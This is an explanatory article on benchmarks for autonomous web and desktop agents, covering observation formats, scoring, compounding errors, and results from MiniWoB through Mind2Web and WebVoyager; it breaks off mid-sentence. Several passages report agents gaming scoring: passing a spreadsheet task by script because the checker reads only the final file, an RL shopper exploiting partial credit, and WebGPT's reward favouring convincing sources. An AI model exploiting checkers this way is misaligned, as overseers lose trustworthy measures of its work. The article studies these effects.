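# Benchmarks and systems for autonomous web and device-control agents

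## What is a web or device-control agent, and how is one tested?

A web or device-control agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer. It can open pages, press buttons, fill in forms, edit files and run commands. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent repeatedly observes the screen and chooses an action until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. In nearly all recent systems, a large language model chooses the actions. The model takes in text, and usually images, but produces only text, so it needs other software to click or type. This software, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model prompts, tools and memory and turns its written commands into clicks and keystrokes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, lists two commercial examples, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, among the systems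 that already browse the web, manage files and write code for their users.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Researchers have built benchmarks for this kind of agent since 2017, first with toy web pages and later with working copies of shops, desktops, phones and software projects. Scores depend heavily on what the agent could see, which actions it could take and how the testers judged success.

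### One task, step by step

A user might give an agent a small job in a web shop, such as "Change my delivery address to 14 Mill Lane, York, YO1 7EP." The scaffold gives the model this instruction and a first observation, a description of the shop's front page, in which one line might read [12] link "My Account". The model writes a sentence or two of reasoning and then a command, click [12]. The scaffold clicks the link in a real browser, waits for the new page and sends the model a description of it. On the account page the model picks "Address Book", and on the next page "Edit", which opens a form containing the old address. The model replaces the street, city and postcode in three more actions, presses "Save" with the seventh, and declares the task finished with the eighth.

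After the sixth action, the screen shows the new address, but the shop's database still holds the old one. An agent that stops there has failed, although a screenshot of its last page would look correct.

A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including its observations, actions and any written reasoning. The scaffold determines how much of the trajectory the model can look back on. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark on working copies of websites, prompted models with the instruction, the current page and the previous action. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, supplied the latest three observations and actions. These limits matter little for a short task like changing an address. On a longer task, the agent may lose a fact it read ten pages ago unless it wrote it down.

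### What the agent sees

The most literal way to show a model the address form is to give it the page source, the HTML code from which the browser draws the page. The source includes everything the site sends, even menus that nobody has opened yet, so it is long and mostly irrelevant.

The accessibility tree is a shorter text description of the buttons, fields and labels on a screen. Software makers originally provided it for the screen readers that blind people use. Each entry gives an element's role (such as "link"), its text, and properties such as whether the keyboard can select it. The tree is compact for a web page but can be enormous for a whole desktop. Xie and colleagues found that the raw desktop tree ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read text, and they cut it down to a table of names, texts, positions and sizes before giving it to any model.

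Many scaffolds go further and reduce a page to a numbered list of the things one can click or type into. In a sample list from *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark on the business software Salesforce, entry 6 is a button labelled "Guidance Center" and entry 15 is a search box, but entries 16, 18 and 20 are labelled only "Expand". An agent with only the list would have to guess from the neighbouring lines what each of them opens. Developers also fill in accessibility information unevenly. *Tactile* (2026) describes accessibility trees in real applications as often incomplete, noisy, stale or misleading, and argues for combining them with vision.

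Screenshots don't depend on hidden labels and they work on every platform, which is why *OS-Omni* (2026) uses screenshots alone as its main setting and notes a wider trend in that direction. But the agent then has to handle grounding, which means turning an intention such as "press Save" into the right element or screen position. An agent given a list of elements names an entry, while one given a screenshot must, as *HealthAdminBench* (2026) explains, infer both the correct action and where on the screen to perform it. A screenshot also shows only what is currently in view. In an extreme case from the *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), a Windows desktop is magnified to 150%, and the control the agent needs may be outside the visible area until the agent moves the view.

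Numbered marks are a compromise in which the scaffold draws a numbered box around every clickable element on the screenshot, and the agent answers with a number. This removes most of the need to aim clicks. However, Xie and colleagues took the boxes from the accessibility tree, so a button missing from the tree got no mark. They also suspected that marks hurt the agent's performance on crowded screens, such as a spreadsheet where every cell is an element, and noted that some operations need a precise point that no box identifies.

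None of these formats is best for every model. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same short web tasks with an accessibility tree plus screenshot, numbered marks, and a bare screenshot with coordinates. Changing only the format affected a model's results considerably. Numbered marks helped the models that were poor at aiming clicks, while GPT-5.4 did better without them.

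### What the agent can do

How an agent acts usually depends on what it sees. If the elements are numbered, it can choose a target from a list, as in a multiple-choice question. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the agent writes click [1582] to press the "Add to Cart" button. If the agent sees only pixels, it writes something like click(300, 540), and an error of a few dozen pixels makes it click the wrong thing or nothing at all. But coordinates allow dragging, drawing and right-clicking in any program, including programs with unlabelled buttons.

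An agent that uses the keyboard doesn't have to aim at a point on the screen either, but it must know the shortcuts and keep track of which field will receive its keystrokes. In one condition of the *A11y-CUA Dataset*, the agent can use only the keyboard, as many blind computer users do.

The most powerful format is code. In OSWorld, the agent clicks and types by writing Python, so it can put these actions in a loop. Some scaffolds add a command line. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, combines clicking and typing with shell commands on the same virtual machine. Letting an agent write code can change what a task measures. In a review of OSWorld, the research organisation Epoch AI discusses a task to fill every blank cell of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this with the mouse, but a model can pass by writing a short script, because the test checks only the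 finished spreadsheet.

Most action formats also include a few actions that don't operate the interface. OSWorld, for example, has actions for waiting, declaring the task finished and declaring it impossible.

### The parts of a benchmark

To turn the address change into a test, someone has to write the instruction and fix the starting state, in which the customer has an account with an old address on file and a browser is open at the shop's front page. Xie and colleagues started many tasks with files open and windows arranged, since people tend to ask for help partway through their work. In this test, the environment is the shop. A live shop changes its layout, blocks automated visitors and keeps any changes the last agent made, so many testers run their own working copy, called a self-hosted environment, which they can reset to the same state before every attempt. For desktops, testers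 usually use a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can restore from a saved snapshot.

The step budget is the maximum number of steps an agent can take in one attempt. Xie and colleagues allowed 15, while *OSWorld 2.0* tests agents with 150, 300 and 500. Budgets are hard to compare across scaffolds because one step may include several actions. Guan and colleagues gave all agents 20 steps, but one of their scaffolds allowed up to four actions per step, for a maximum of 80 actions.

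When the attempt ends, a checker decides whether it succeeded. Usually this is a small program that inspects the result, not the steps the agent took. For the address change, it would look up the customer's record and compare the street, city and postcode. A careful checker also rules out near misses. One task by Guan and colleagues shows three similar tables, for orders, invoices and payouts, and asks for two filters on the invoices. Its checker requires that the agent pressed the invoice table's "Apply" button and left the other two tables alone. For tasks that ask a question, Zhou and colleagues compared some answers with a reference word for word, searched others for required phrases, and had a language model judge answers that could be phrased in many ways, such as travel times. They also included requests that nobody could fulfil, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not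 publish, where the right response is to say so.

The main measure is normally the success rate, the share of tasks completed in full. Long tasks often also have a partial score, the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent satisfied, whether or not it finished the task. *OSWorld 2.0* has about 27 checkpoints per task. A partial score distinguishes an agent that did nearly everything from one that did nothing, but an agent can score well and still fail the customer, for example by sending a parcel to their old address.

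The human baseline is the success rate of people on the same tasks. For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues asked five computer science graduate students to do one task from each of 170 templates. Xie and colleagues used computer science students who had not seen the software before. Both groups were capable newcomers, and experts might do better, so the baseline is not a ceiling. In the WebArena sample, about half of the human failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the job partly done.

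### The same thing in notation

Researchers often write such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting with incomplete information. It has five parts, (S, O, A, T, R):

- S is the set of possible states of the environment, including everything in its files and databases.
- O is the set of observations the agent can receive.
- A is the set of actions it can take.
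- T is the transition rule: from state s_t, action a_t leads to the next state s_(t+1) = T(s_t, a_t).
- R is the reward, here the checker's verdict, a number from 0 to 1.

The agent is then a rule π that picks the next action from the instruction i and the history so far:

a_t = π(i, o_1, …, o_t, a_1, …, a_(t−1))

The rule π takes observations as input because the agent has no direct access to the state. After the sixth action of the address change, the observation o_t contains the new postcode, but the state s_t still contains the old one. Two different states can produce the same observation, in which case the agent can tell them apart only by remembering what it did or by taking another action to check. Training changes π, either by having the model reproduce recorded human actions (behaviour cloning) or by rewarding its own successful attempts (reinforcement learning).

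Xie and colleagues assign the reward, R, at the final step, whereas WebArena computes it from the whole sequence of actions and states. A checker that reads only the end state will miss damage the agent does along the way, unless that damage remains in a part of the state that is checked.

### Why small errors matter

Suppose that every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that a single wrong step ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. At 95% per step, which sounds respectable, the eight-action address change works out at 0.95^8 ≈ 0.66, a failure one time in three. Longer tasks look much worse:

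| Reliability per step | Number of steps | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 318 | 0.04 |

An agent needs about 30 steps for an average task in the first OSWorld. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a level s, which gives n ≈ ln(s)/ln(p). For an even chance of success, that is about 14 steps at 95% per-step reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Improving from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a one-step test, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

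This assumes that accuracy per step is constant and independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions and add that real models break them.

Agents can recover from some mistakes, which p^n doesn't account for. An agent that notices it has mistyped a postcode can correct it with an extra action or two. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 trajectories from software, command-line and scientific tasks and found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained an identifiable first mistake. Under p^n that figure would be zero. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) suggests that the figure is still low because the mistakes behind failures on long desktop tasks are mostly silent errors of judgement, which agents rarely notice without a hint.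 Mistakes also make runs longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The 318 calls above may therefore include detours and repairs, in which case using 318 as n overstates the task's difficulty.

The other departure is that errors come in clusters. In the software runs of Rahman and colleagues, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If those two rates held throughout, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. About 23% of thirty-step runs would be free of mistakes if errors occurred independently at that rate. With clustering, the share would be about 40%, because more of the errors would fall in runs that had already gone wrong.

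Clustered errors can also hurt performance. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a trivial running sum and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more errors. A model that does this performs worse than its first-step accuracy would predict. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were largely unaffected.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on chains of requests to web services rather than on screens. Based on success rates for single parts, the formula predicted that models would complete 41% of twenty-part chains, but they completed 74%. The gap is partly an artefact, since the checker for a chain does not re-examine every intermediate part, but it also reflects a real tendency for a model that succeeds on the early parts of a given chain to succeed on the later ones.

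A related dispute concerns failure over time instead of over steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. This model fitted data on software and research tasks reasonably well, and Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from mistakes. Ord later dropped the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task.

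That conclusion may not follow either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk of failure, can produce the same curve. In an invented example, half the tasks have a reliability of 0.99 per step and the other half 0.90. The average success rate at 30 steps is 39%. Squaring it predicts 15% at 60 steps, but the true average is 27%, because by then nearly all the successes come from the easy half. The agent therefore appears to become more reliable as a task goes on, even though its reliability per step is constant within each task.

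So p^n is a poor way to predict success on long tasks from results on short ones, although it often gets the shape of the decline right. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted several curves to success rates at different task lengths, and exponential decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The decay rate has to come from measurements on long tasks.

### Browsers, devices and code repositories

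Browser benchmarks confine the agent to web pages. They can use any of the observation formats above, and the environment may be a toy page, a self-hosted copy of a site or the live web. Some tests use no working site and instead score the agent's choices against demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing the task.

Device-control benchmarks give the agent an entire desktop or phone, with its files, settings and multiple applications. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a Windows benchmark, credits OSWorld with being the first benchmark to use a real computer and AndroidWorld with being the first to use a real mobile operating system. Accessibility information is less consistently available in these environments than on the web, which makes grounding harder.

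Grounding hardly arises in a code repository, the folder of files that makes up a software project, because the agent reads text, runs commands and edits files. Its task is typically to fix a fault that a user has reported, and the project's automated tests serve as the checker. Running the tests also gives the agent a plain error message when its work is wrong, which few web pages do. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents usually overlooked their own mistakes but still recovered from most of them, because a failing test or an error report revealed the problem.

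## What did the first simulated web pages show?

The first benchmarks for web agents tested small skills on tiny artificial pages. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents complete web tasks with low-level mouse and keyboard actions. Its best-known part is MiniWoB, a public set of 80 tasks. Each task is a 160-by-210-pixel page with an instruction to, for example, press a named button, tick certain boxes, log in with a given password or forward an email. A script fills in new names and values for every attempt, so an agent can't pass by memorising one page.

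### Why random exploration failed

In most of these tasks, the agent gets its reward only when the attempt ends. This makes reinforcement learning hard, because the agent starts out acting more or less at random and learns from the attempts that succeed. On a page with 20 elements, a random series of four clicks will match a particular correct series about once in 160,000 tries.

In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) copied a much harder real form, the Alaska Airlines flight search, into the MiniWoB format. The form has over 200 elements and typically takes at least 11 actions. They estimated that a random agent's chance of earning any reward was below 10^-20, even with partial credit for correct fields.

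Shi and colleagues tried to get round this with behaviour cloning followed by reinforcement learning, using about ten minutes of demonstrations per task (roughly 200 on average), but it didn't help much. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) reports that cloning alone had solved only 5% more tasks than random actions.

Humphreys and colleagues also compared the 2017 agent's scores with those of paid participants, estimating some of the older scores from charts. The agent closed a simple dialog box every time, as people did. But it scored only 0.31 at clicking a named link, compared with 0.99 for people, and 0.08 at finding a link behind one of several tabs, compared with 0.97. It never succeeded in copying a value from a table into a text box. It beat people at clicking moving items, 0.78 to 0.18, probably because network lag spoiled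 the participants' timing.

### Narrowing the search with workflows

Liu and colleagues found that an agent trained by cloning followed by reinforcement learning failed in two common ways, both because it had fit a few demonstrations too closely. It pressed "Submit" before ticking all the boxes, probably because every demonstration includes that press while the boxes differ from one to the next. It also got stuck ticking and unticking the same box.

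Their alternative, workflow-guided exploration, uses demonstrations only to decide which actions are worth trying. For an instruction such as "Forward Bob's message to Alice", it works like this:

1. A person demonstrates the task, and software records every click and keystroke together with the state of the page.
2. For each recorded action, a program lists the general descriptions that fit it. A click on Bob's email fits "click an element near the text 'Bob'", but also "click any element of this type". A workflow is a sequence of such descriptions, one per step.
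3. On a new page, an exploration policy samples a description for each step and then picks at random among the actions that fit it.
4. If the attempt succeeds, the program saves it. The policy adjusts the weight of each description according to the rewards it leads to.
5. A neural network trains on the saved successes and on attempts of its own. This network is the agent that takes the test.

If a page has 40 elements and the task takes four clicks, free exploration has about 2.6 million possible sequences. If each description leaves four candidates, only 256 remain. The policy still has to find good descriptions, since some are too specific to one demonstration and others match nearly everything on the page. But it has few parameters to learn because its choices depend only on the demonstration and the step number, not on the page.

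A policy that ignores the page can't do the tasks reliably, but a network can learn from its occasional successes. On an email task, workflows alone succeeded 3% of the time, and the network trained on those successes reached 99%. The same network reached 43% when trained with behavioral cloning and reinforcement learning instead.

Liu and colleagues also built harder tasks, which they released as MiniWoB++. These include longer lists, instructions in varied wording, and forms whose fields change order. Success rose from 5% to 100% on forms with changing field order, and from 0% to 84% on tasks with up to twelve boxes to tick. However, the method failed completely at acting on every matching post in a social media feed, which takes up to 12 steps.

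On several of the hardest tasks, ten demonstrations used in this way beat 1,000 used for cloning. On the original Alaska Airlines task, one demonstration was enough for an average reward of 0.97, compared with 0.57 for the 2017 system, which used about 80 demonstrations. The selection of tasks was favourable, though, because Liu and colleagues kept only the 40 of the 80 MiniWoB tasks that can be done by clicking page elements and entering text copied from the instruction.

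Another way to handle rare rewards was to start with easier tasks. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019) trained an agent on smaller, automatically generated instructions, and the agent reached a 100% success rate on several difficult tasks without human demonstrations.

### CC-Net and 6,300 hours of demonstrations

Humphreys and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, went back to the plain combination from 2017 with about 400 times as much data. They paid 77 people to spend about 6,300 hours recording over 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 MiniWoB++ tasks, or about 23,000 per task.

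The agent, CC-Net, received the screen image and the page's DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's structured list of everything on the page. It used a mouse and keyboard, plus a command that typed any of the text strings the task supplied. CC-Net was a single network trained on all the tasks at once, with equal weight given to imitating people and earning rewards. Its average score across the 104 tasks matched the human average.

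Humphreys and colleagues then tested cloning and reinforcement learning separately, and each did much worse than the two combined. The mean scores below show how uneven progress was, even on tasks that look alike to a person.

| Task | People | 2017 agent | Workflow-guided (2018) | CC-Net, cloning only | CC-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a named button | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
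| Tick the named boxes | 0.97 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Log in | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Search and open a given result | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Delete a file in a terminal | 0.88 | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | −0.01 |

With a thousandth of the demonstrations, about six hours' worth, the mixture did no better than reinforcement learning alone. Scores kept rising with more demonstrations, up to the full dataset. This supports Humphreys and colleagues' view that the 2017 method mainly lacked data, although they had the resources for only one training run per condition.

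Unlike a person, CC-Net relied more on the page's DOM than on its image. Its performance fell by 75% without the DOM and by much less without the image. Even tasks about drawn shapes could be solved without the image, because MiniWoB++ lists the shapes in the DOM. When the researchers removed the ready-made text strings, the agent instead highlighted words in the instruction and dragged them into the form, a method it had learned from the demonstrations.

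### Shopping among a million products

MiniWoB pages contain little real language. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated shop with 1,181,436 products taken from Amazon and collected 12,087 written requests for it. The agent can search, open products, read descriptions, choose options such as size or colour, and buy. A purchase ends the attempt and triggers an automatic reward:

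r = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price within limit) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. The checker tests for two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one colour option and the price limit. The agent never sees the attribute labels. If it buys a waterproof, soft-soled pair within budget but in plain black, it meets three of the four conditions and gets a reward of 3/4. The type match lowers the reward for products of an obviously different kind. Only a reward of exactly 1 counts as success, but any product that meets every condition is accepted.

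| Shopper | Average reward × 100 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: search the request, buy the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Imitation of people | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Expert human shoppers | 82.1 | 59.6% |

The experts were the seven best of 13 trained workers, and the average worker succeeded about half the time. Yao and colleagues attribute some of the human failures to impatience and inconsistency.

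Reinforcement learning raised the average reward but slightly lowered the success rate. The agent visited 4.8 pages per attempt instead of 9.4, and it matched more attributes and prices but fewer options. Because the reward gave partial credit, the agent could still score well when it chose a product in the wrong size.

The agent's main weakness was choosing the right product and options, rather than searching for them. Yao and colleagues gave a program access to the hidden reward and let it try every option of every product in the search results. It succeeded 85.4% of the time with the customer's request as its only search query. Pre-training on language also helped the agent. Its success rate fell by nearly two-thirds when they replaced the pre-trained language model that chose its clicks with one trained from scratch.

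### A language model with a text browser

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had already given a large language model a browser, but to answer questions rather than fill in forms. The agent, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, read pages as text and wrote commands to search with Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or save a quotation. At each step it received only a written summary of the current state, which was also its only memory of earlier steps. After browsing, it wrote an answer supported by the quotations it had saved.

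Nakano and colleagues first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations. They also collected around 21,500 comparisons, in which people chose the better of two answers, and used most of them to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people will prefer. The strongest system wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model rated highest, a method called best-of-n selection.

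People preferred these selected answers to the imitation model's single answers 68% of the time. For answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the figure was 58%, and combining the two methods added little. Selection likely did better partly because 64 attempts can visit many more websites than one, and the reward model can judge what they found afterwards.

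On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, people preferred the system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the forum's top-voted answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues took the 56% as evidence of human-level use of the text browser. That interpretation is generous, because the comparison was between the best of 64 machine attempts and one human attempt. The judges also relied on the references supplied with each answer, and the researchers warn that this rewards a model for picking convincing sources over representative ones. On separate questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, 75% of the system's answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative.

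### From training to prompting

WebGPT still needed thousands of demonstrations to learn its commands. In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) skipped training and instead prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the HTML of a MiniWoB++ page and two or three worked examples.

The model first writes a plan, then looks for problems in it and writes a better one. At each step, it proposes an action from the plan and revises that action to fit the current page. For example, "Click the email from Bob" becomes a click on a specific element. If the result isn't a valid command, the model rewrites it, up to three times. Without this last check, the success rate on the easier tasks fell by 60%.

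Across 55 tasks, Kim and colleagues' agent scored 41% higher than a language model trained on 12,000 demonstrations. The full CC-Net did better than the agent, but it could pick its text from supplied strings. The agent scored 6% higher than a version of CC-Net without those strings.

The choice of tasks helped them. GPT-3.5 could handle only about 4,000 tokens at once, so they left out flight booking and date picking, where CC-Net did well, and shortened the email and social media lists to between three and six items. They also added tasks on which CC-Net had done poorly, including the terminal task. Still, they used only two or three examples per task instead of 23,000, which made it practical to try an agent on a new task. The remaining failures were mostly on tasks that needed planning ahead, such as tic-tac-toe, or a view of the rendered page, such as counting shapes.

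Later in 2023, *Synapse*, which used complete trajectories as examples in its prompts, became the first prompted method to reach human-level performance on MiniWoB++. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) ran a version with 119 tasks, but much of it is now easy for current models. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, had already saturated many of its task categories.

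On a sample of four groups that remained hard, however, the same model succeeded in 42 of 100 first attempts. It managed only 24% on the social media task where workflow-guided exploration had failed and CC-Net had scored 0.75 after training on that task. Yet *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents have passed the human baseline on OSWorld's full desktops. So a high score on a harder benchmark doesn't guarantee that a model, especially a smaller one, can reliably use every simple widget.

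### What the small pages left out

MiniWoB pages have only about 10 to 50 elements, while the Alaska Airlines form has over 200. An agent can read the whole MiniWoB page at every step, so it rarely has to work out which part matters. Still, Kim and colleagues found that some MiniWoB++ pages were too long for their models. WebShop has longer product texts, but Yao and colleagues trained and tested their agents on a simplified version of each page with most of the code removed.

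MiniWoB also hides little from the agent. It has no customer database that could differ from what is on the screen, and no earlier pages to remember. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes the tasks as exercises for individual widgets, such as sliders and drag targets, and places similar exercises in multi-page sites that keep the changes an agent makes. Memory is useful in WebShop because a good shopper compares several products and may return to the first, but WebShop's agents did this badly. When Yao and colleagues gave the imitation agent a record of its previous page and last five actions, its average reward fell from 59.9 to 57.3.

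The instructions were also unusually clear. Humphreys and colleagues point out that MiniWoB++ uses scripted requests that its code maps precisely to a reward, which avoids having to work out what a person means. The successful routes are also mostly short and similar. Workflow-guided exploration depends on this, because it searches only near a demonstrator's path. On a real site, a user might reach the same result through a menu, a search box or an emailed link, and a fair checker has to accept all three routes. WebArena later addressed this by using working copies of entire sites and checking the outcome.

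It is hard to judge from these early results how an agent would cope with an unfamiliar site. CC-Net was tested on the same 104 tasks it had trained on, though with different names and values. Even a small change to a task could lower an agent's success rate. The agent of Liu and colleagues ticked up to six boxes perfectly after training on tasks of that size, but succeeded only 64% of the time if it had trained on at most three boxes.

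Yao and colleagues also tested their shopping agents on the real Amazon and eBay. Without further training, the agent trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on 25% of requests on Amazon and 21% on eBay, not far below its 28.7% in the simulated shop. People succeeded on 65% of requests on Amazon and 40% on eBay. The agent faced new products and different search engines, but a program first converted every page into the simple format the agent had trained on.

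## What can recorded sessions and live websites measure?

WebShop's agents could shop on the real Amazon only because a program simplified every page for them. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded people doing 2,350 tasks on 137 popular websites and left the pages unsimplified. The average page has 1,135 elements, about 40 times as many as in MiniWoB++. But each recording contains only one way of doing a task. Later benchmarks tested agents on the live web, where they can get credit for any route that completes the task, but sites change and sometimes block automated visitors.

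### How Mind2Web works

Deng and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker received a website and ten sample tasks written by ChatGPT, and proposed new tasks that stated a goal without listing the steps. Workers then did the tasks in a browser. At every step they clicked an element, confirmed it, and chose an operation (click, type or select an option). The recording tool saved the page's code, layout and network traffic.

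The researchers checked all 2,411 recordings and threw out 61. They also removed unnecessary steps from 187 recordings and reworded 390 instructions to match what the worker had done. The remaining tasks take 7.3 actions on average.

About 1,000 of the tasks are for training, and the rest form three tests:

- **New tasks:** 252 tasks on sites that also appear in the training data.
- **New websites:** 177 tasks on unseen sites, although the training data includes similar ones.
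- **New domains:** 912 tasks from two whole areas of the web, information and services, that the training data leaves out.

Element accuracy is the share of steps in which the agent picks the right element. Step success also requires the right operation and, where relevant, the right text. A task succeeds only if every step succeeds.

Real pages were too long for the language models of 2023, so Deng and colleagues used two models. A small one ranked the page's elements and kept the best 50. A larger one then chose among these in groups of five, with "none of these" as a sixth option, until one element was left. The shortlist omitted the right element in 11% to 15% of steps, so the larger model could not choose correctly in those steps.

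| Test | Trained model, step success | Trained model, whole task | GPT-4, step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 52.0% | 5.2% | 36.2% |
| New websites | 38.9% | 5.1% | 30.1% |
| New domains | 39.6% | 2.9% | 26.4% |

The trained model is Flan-T5-XL. GPT-4 had only three examples in its prompt and attempted only 50 tasks per test. No model completed more than 7.1% of tasks in any test. The trained model did much worse on unfamiliar sites, but its step success rate changed little more when the domain was also unfamiliar. Deng and colleagues concluded that the difficulty came mostly from differences in site design rather than subject matter.

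### The trouble with a single recorded path

One Mind2Web task, on the site of the department store Macy's, is to find boys' infant pajamas below $40. Suppose that the worker opened the "Kids" menu, clicked "Baby Boy", clicked "Pajamas" and typed 40 into a maximum-price box. (This route is invented for illustration.) The scoring of an agent might go like this:

1. The agent types "boys infant pajamas" into the search box. This would find the same products, but the recording has a click on "Kids", so the step is wrong.
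2. The software ignores the agent's choice and shows it the page that the worker reached. The agent clicks "Baby Boy", which is right.
3. The agent clicks "Pajamas", which is also right.
4. The agent clicks a ready-made "Under $40" filter instead of typing the number, so the step is wrong.

The agent's step success is 50% and the task counts as a failure, although its first choice followed by its last would have completed the task on the live site.

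The scoring is also too lenient in one way, because every step starts from the worker's page and history. If the agent makes a real mistake, such as opening the menu for adults, it doesn't have to recover from it. So the test can't distinguish an agent that would notice the mistake from one that would fail to recover for the rest of the task.

Deng and colleagues acknowledged that when a task has several valid routes, some could be wrongly marked as failures. They accepted equivalent elements on the same page, but this didn't catch every case. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes an agent that lost credit for choosing a functionally identical element nested deeper in the page's code, and for clicking a text box before typing when the recording had only the typing. Scoring against Android in the Wild, a collection of recorded phone sessions, can also penalize valid actions that differ from the recording.

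### The same tasks, recorded and live

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) compared how agents did on 90 Mind2Web tasks in recorded sessions and on live websites. Their agent, SeeAct, used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. The model looked at a screenshot and described the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. It then picked the matching element from a text shortlist, a step called grounding. In a second version, a person did the grounding, which shows roughly how well the agent would do if that step were perfect.

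For the live runs, the researchers updated details such as flight dates and replaced tasks that no longer worked. A person watched each run, prevented harmful actions such as placing an order, and judged the result.

| Agent | Recorded, no errors | Recorded, one error allowed | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
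| SeeAct, automatic grounding | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, human grounding | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

SeeAct with automatic grounding completed 3 of the 90 tasks on the recordings and 34 on the live sites. The ranking of the agents on the recordings was also wrong. Flan-T5-XL beat both GPT-4 and automatic SeeAct there, especially when one error was allowed, but came last on the live sites. It had probably learned to imitate the workers in the recordings, which helps less when other ways of completing a task also count.

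Human grounding raised SeeAct's live success rate by 13 points, with a larger benefit on longer tasks. Even with it, the agent failed on nearly half of the tasks, so many of its failures had other causes. Numbered marks on the screenshot worked much worse than the text shortlist, with step success of 14% to 24% compared with 33% to 42%. In a sample of 100 grounding errors with marks, GPT-4V invented a label for an unmarked element in 54 cases and matched a box to the wrong label in the other 46.

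Grounding has since improved a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find a described control on the crowded screens of professional software. The same announcement uses Mind2Web only to measure speed.

### WebVoyager and its model judge

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub and Google Flights. The researchers rewrote some Mind2Web tasks, had GPT-4 Turbo generate more in the same style, and checked the results by hand.

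Only 22.3% of the tasks have a fixed set of correct answers. The others ask for things like a summary or today's flight price, so a program can't check the response against a stored answer. People therefore judged each attempt from its screenshots and actions. He and colleagues' agent, which used GPT-4V on screenshots with numbered marks and could take up to 15 steps, succeeded on 59.1% of tasks. A version that read only the accessibility tree succeeded on 40.1%. The difference was largest on sites with calendars and other complex controls. On Google Flights, for example, the success rates were 59.5% and 7.1%.

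Human grading is slow, so He and colleagues also tried GPT-4V as a judge. It received the task, the agent's answer and the screenshots, and decided whether the attempt had succeeded. On 300 tasks, it agreed with people 75.3% of the time when given only the last screenshot and 85.3% when given all of them. With all the screenshots, its agreement with people after correcting for chance was similar to the human graders' agreement with each other before they discussed their decisions.

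He and colleagues then had three models judge agents built on the same three models, which gave these success rates:

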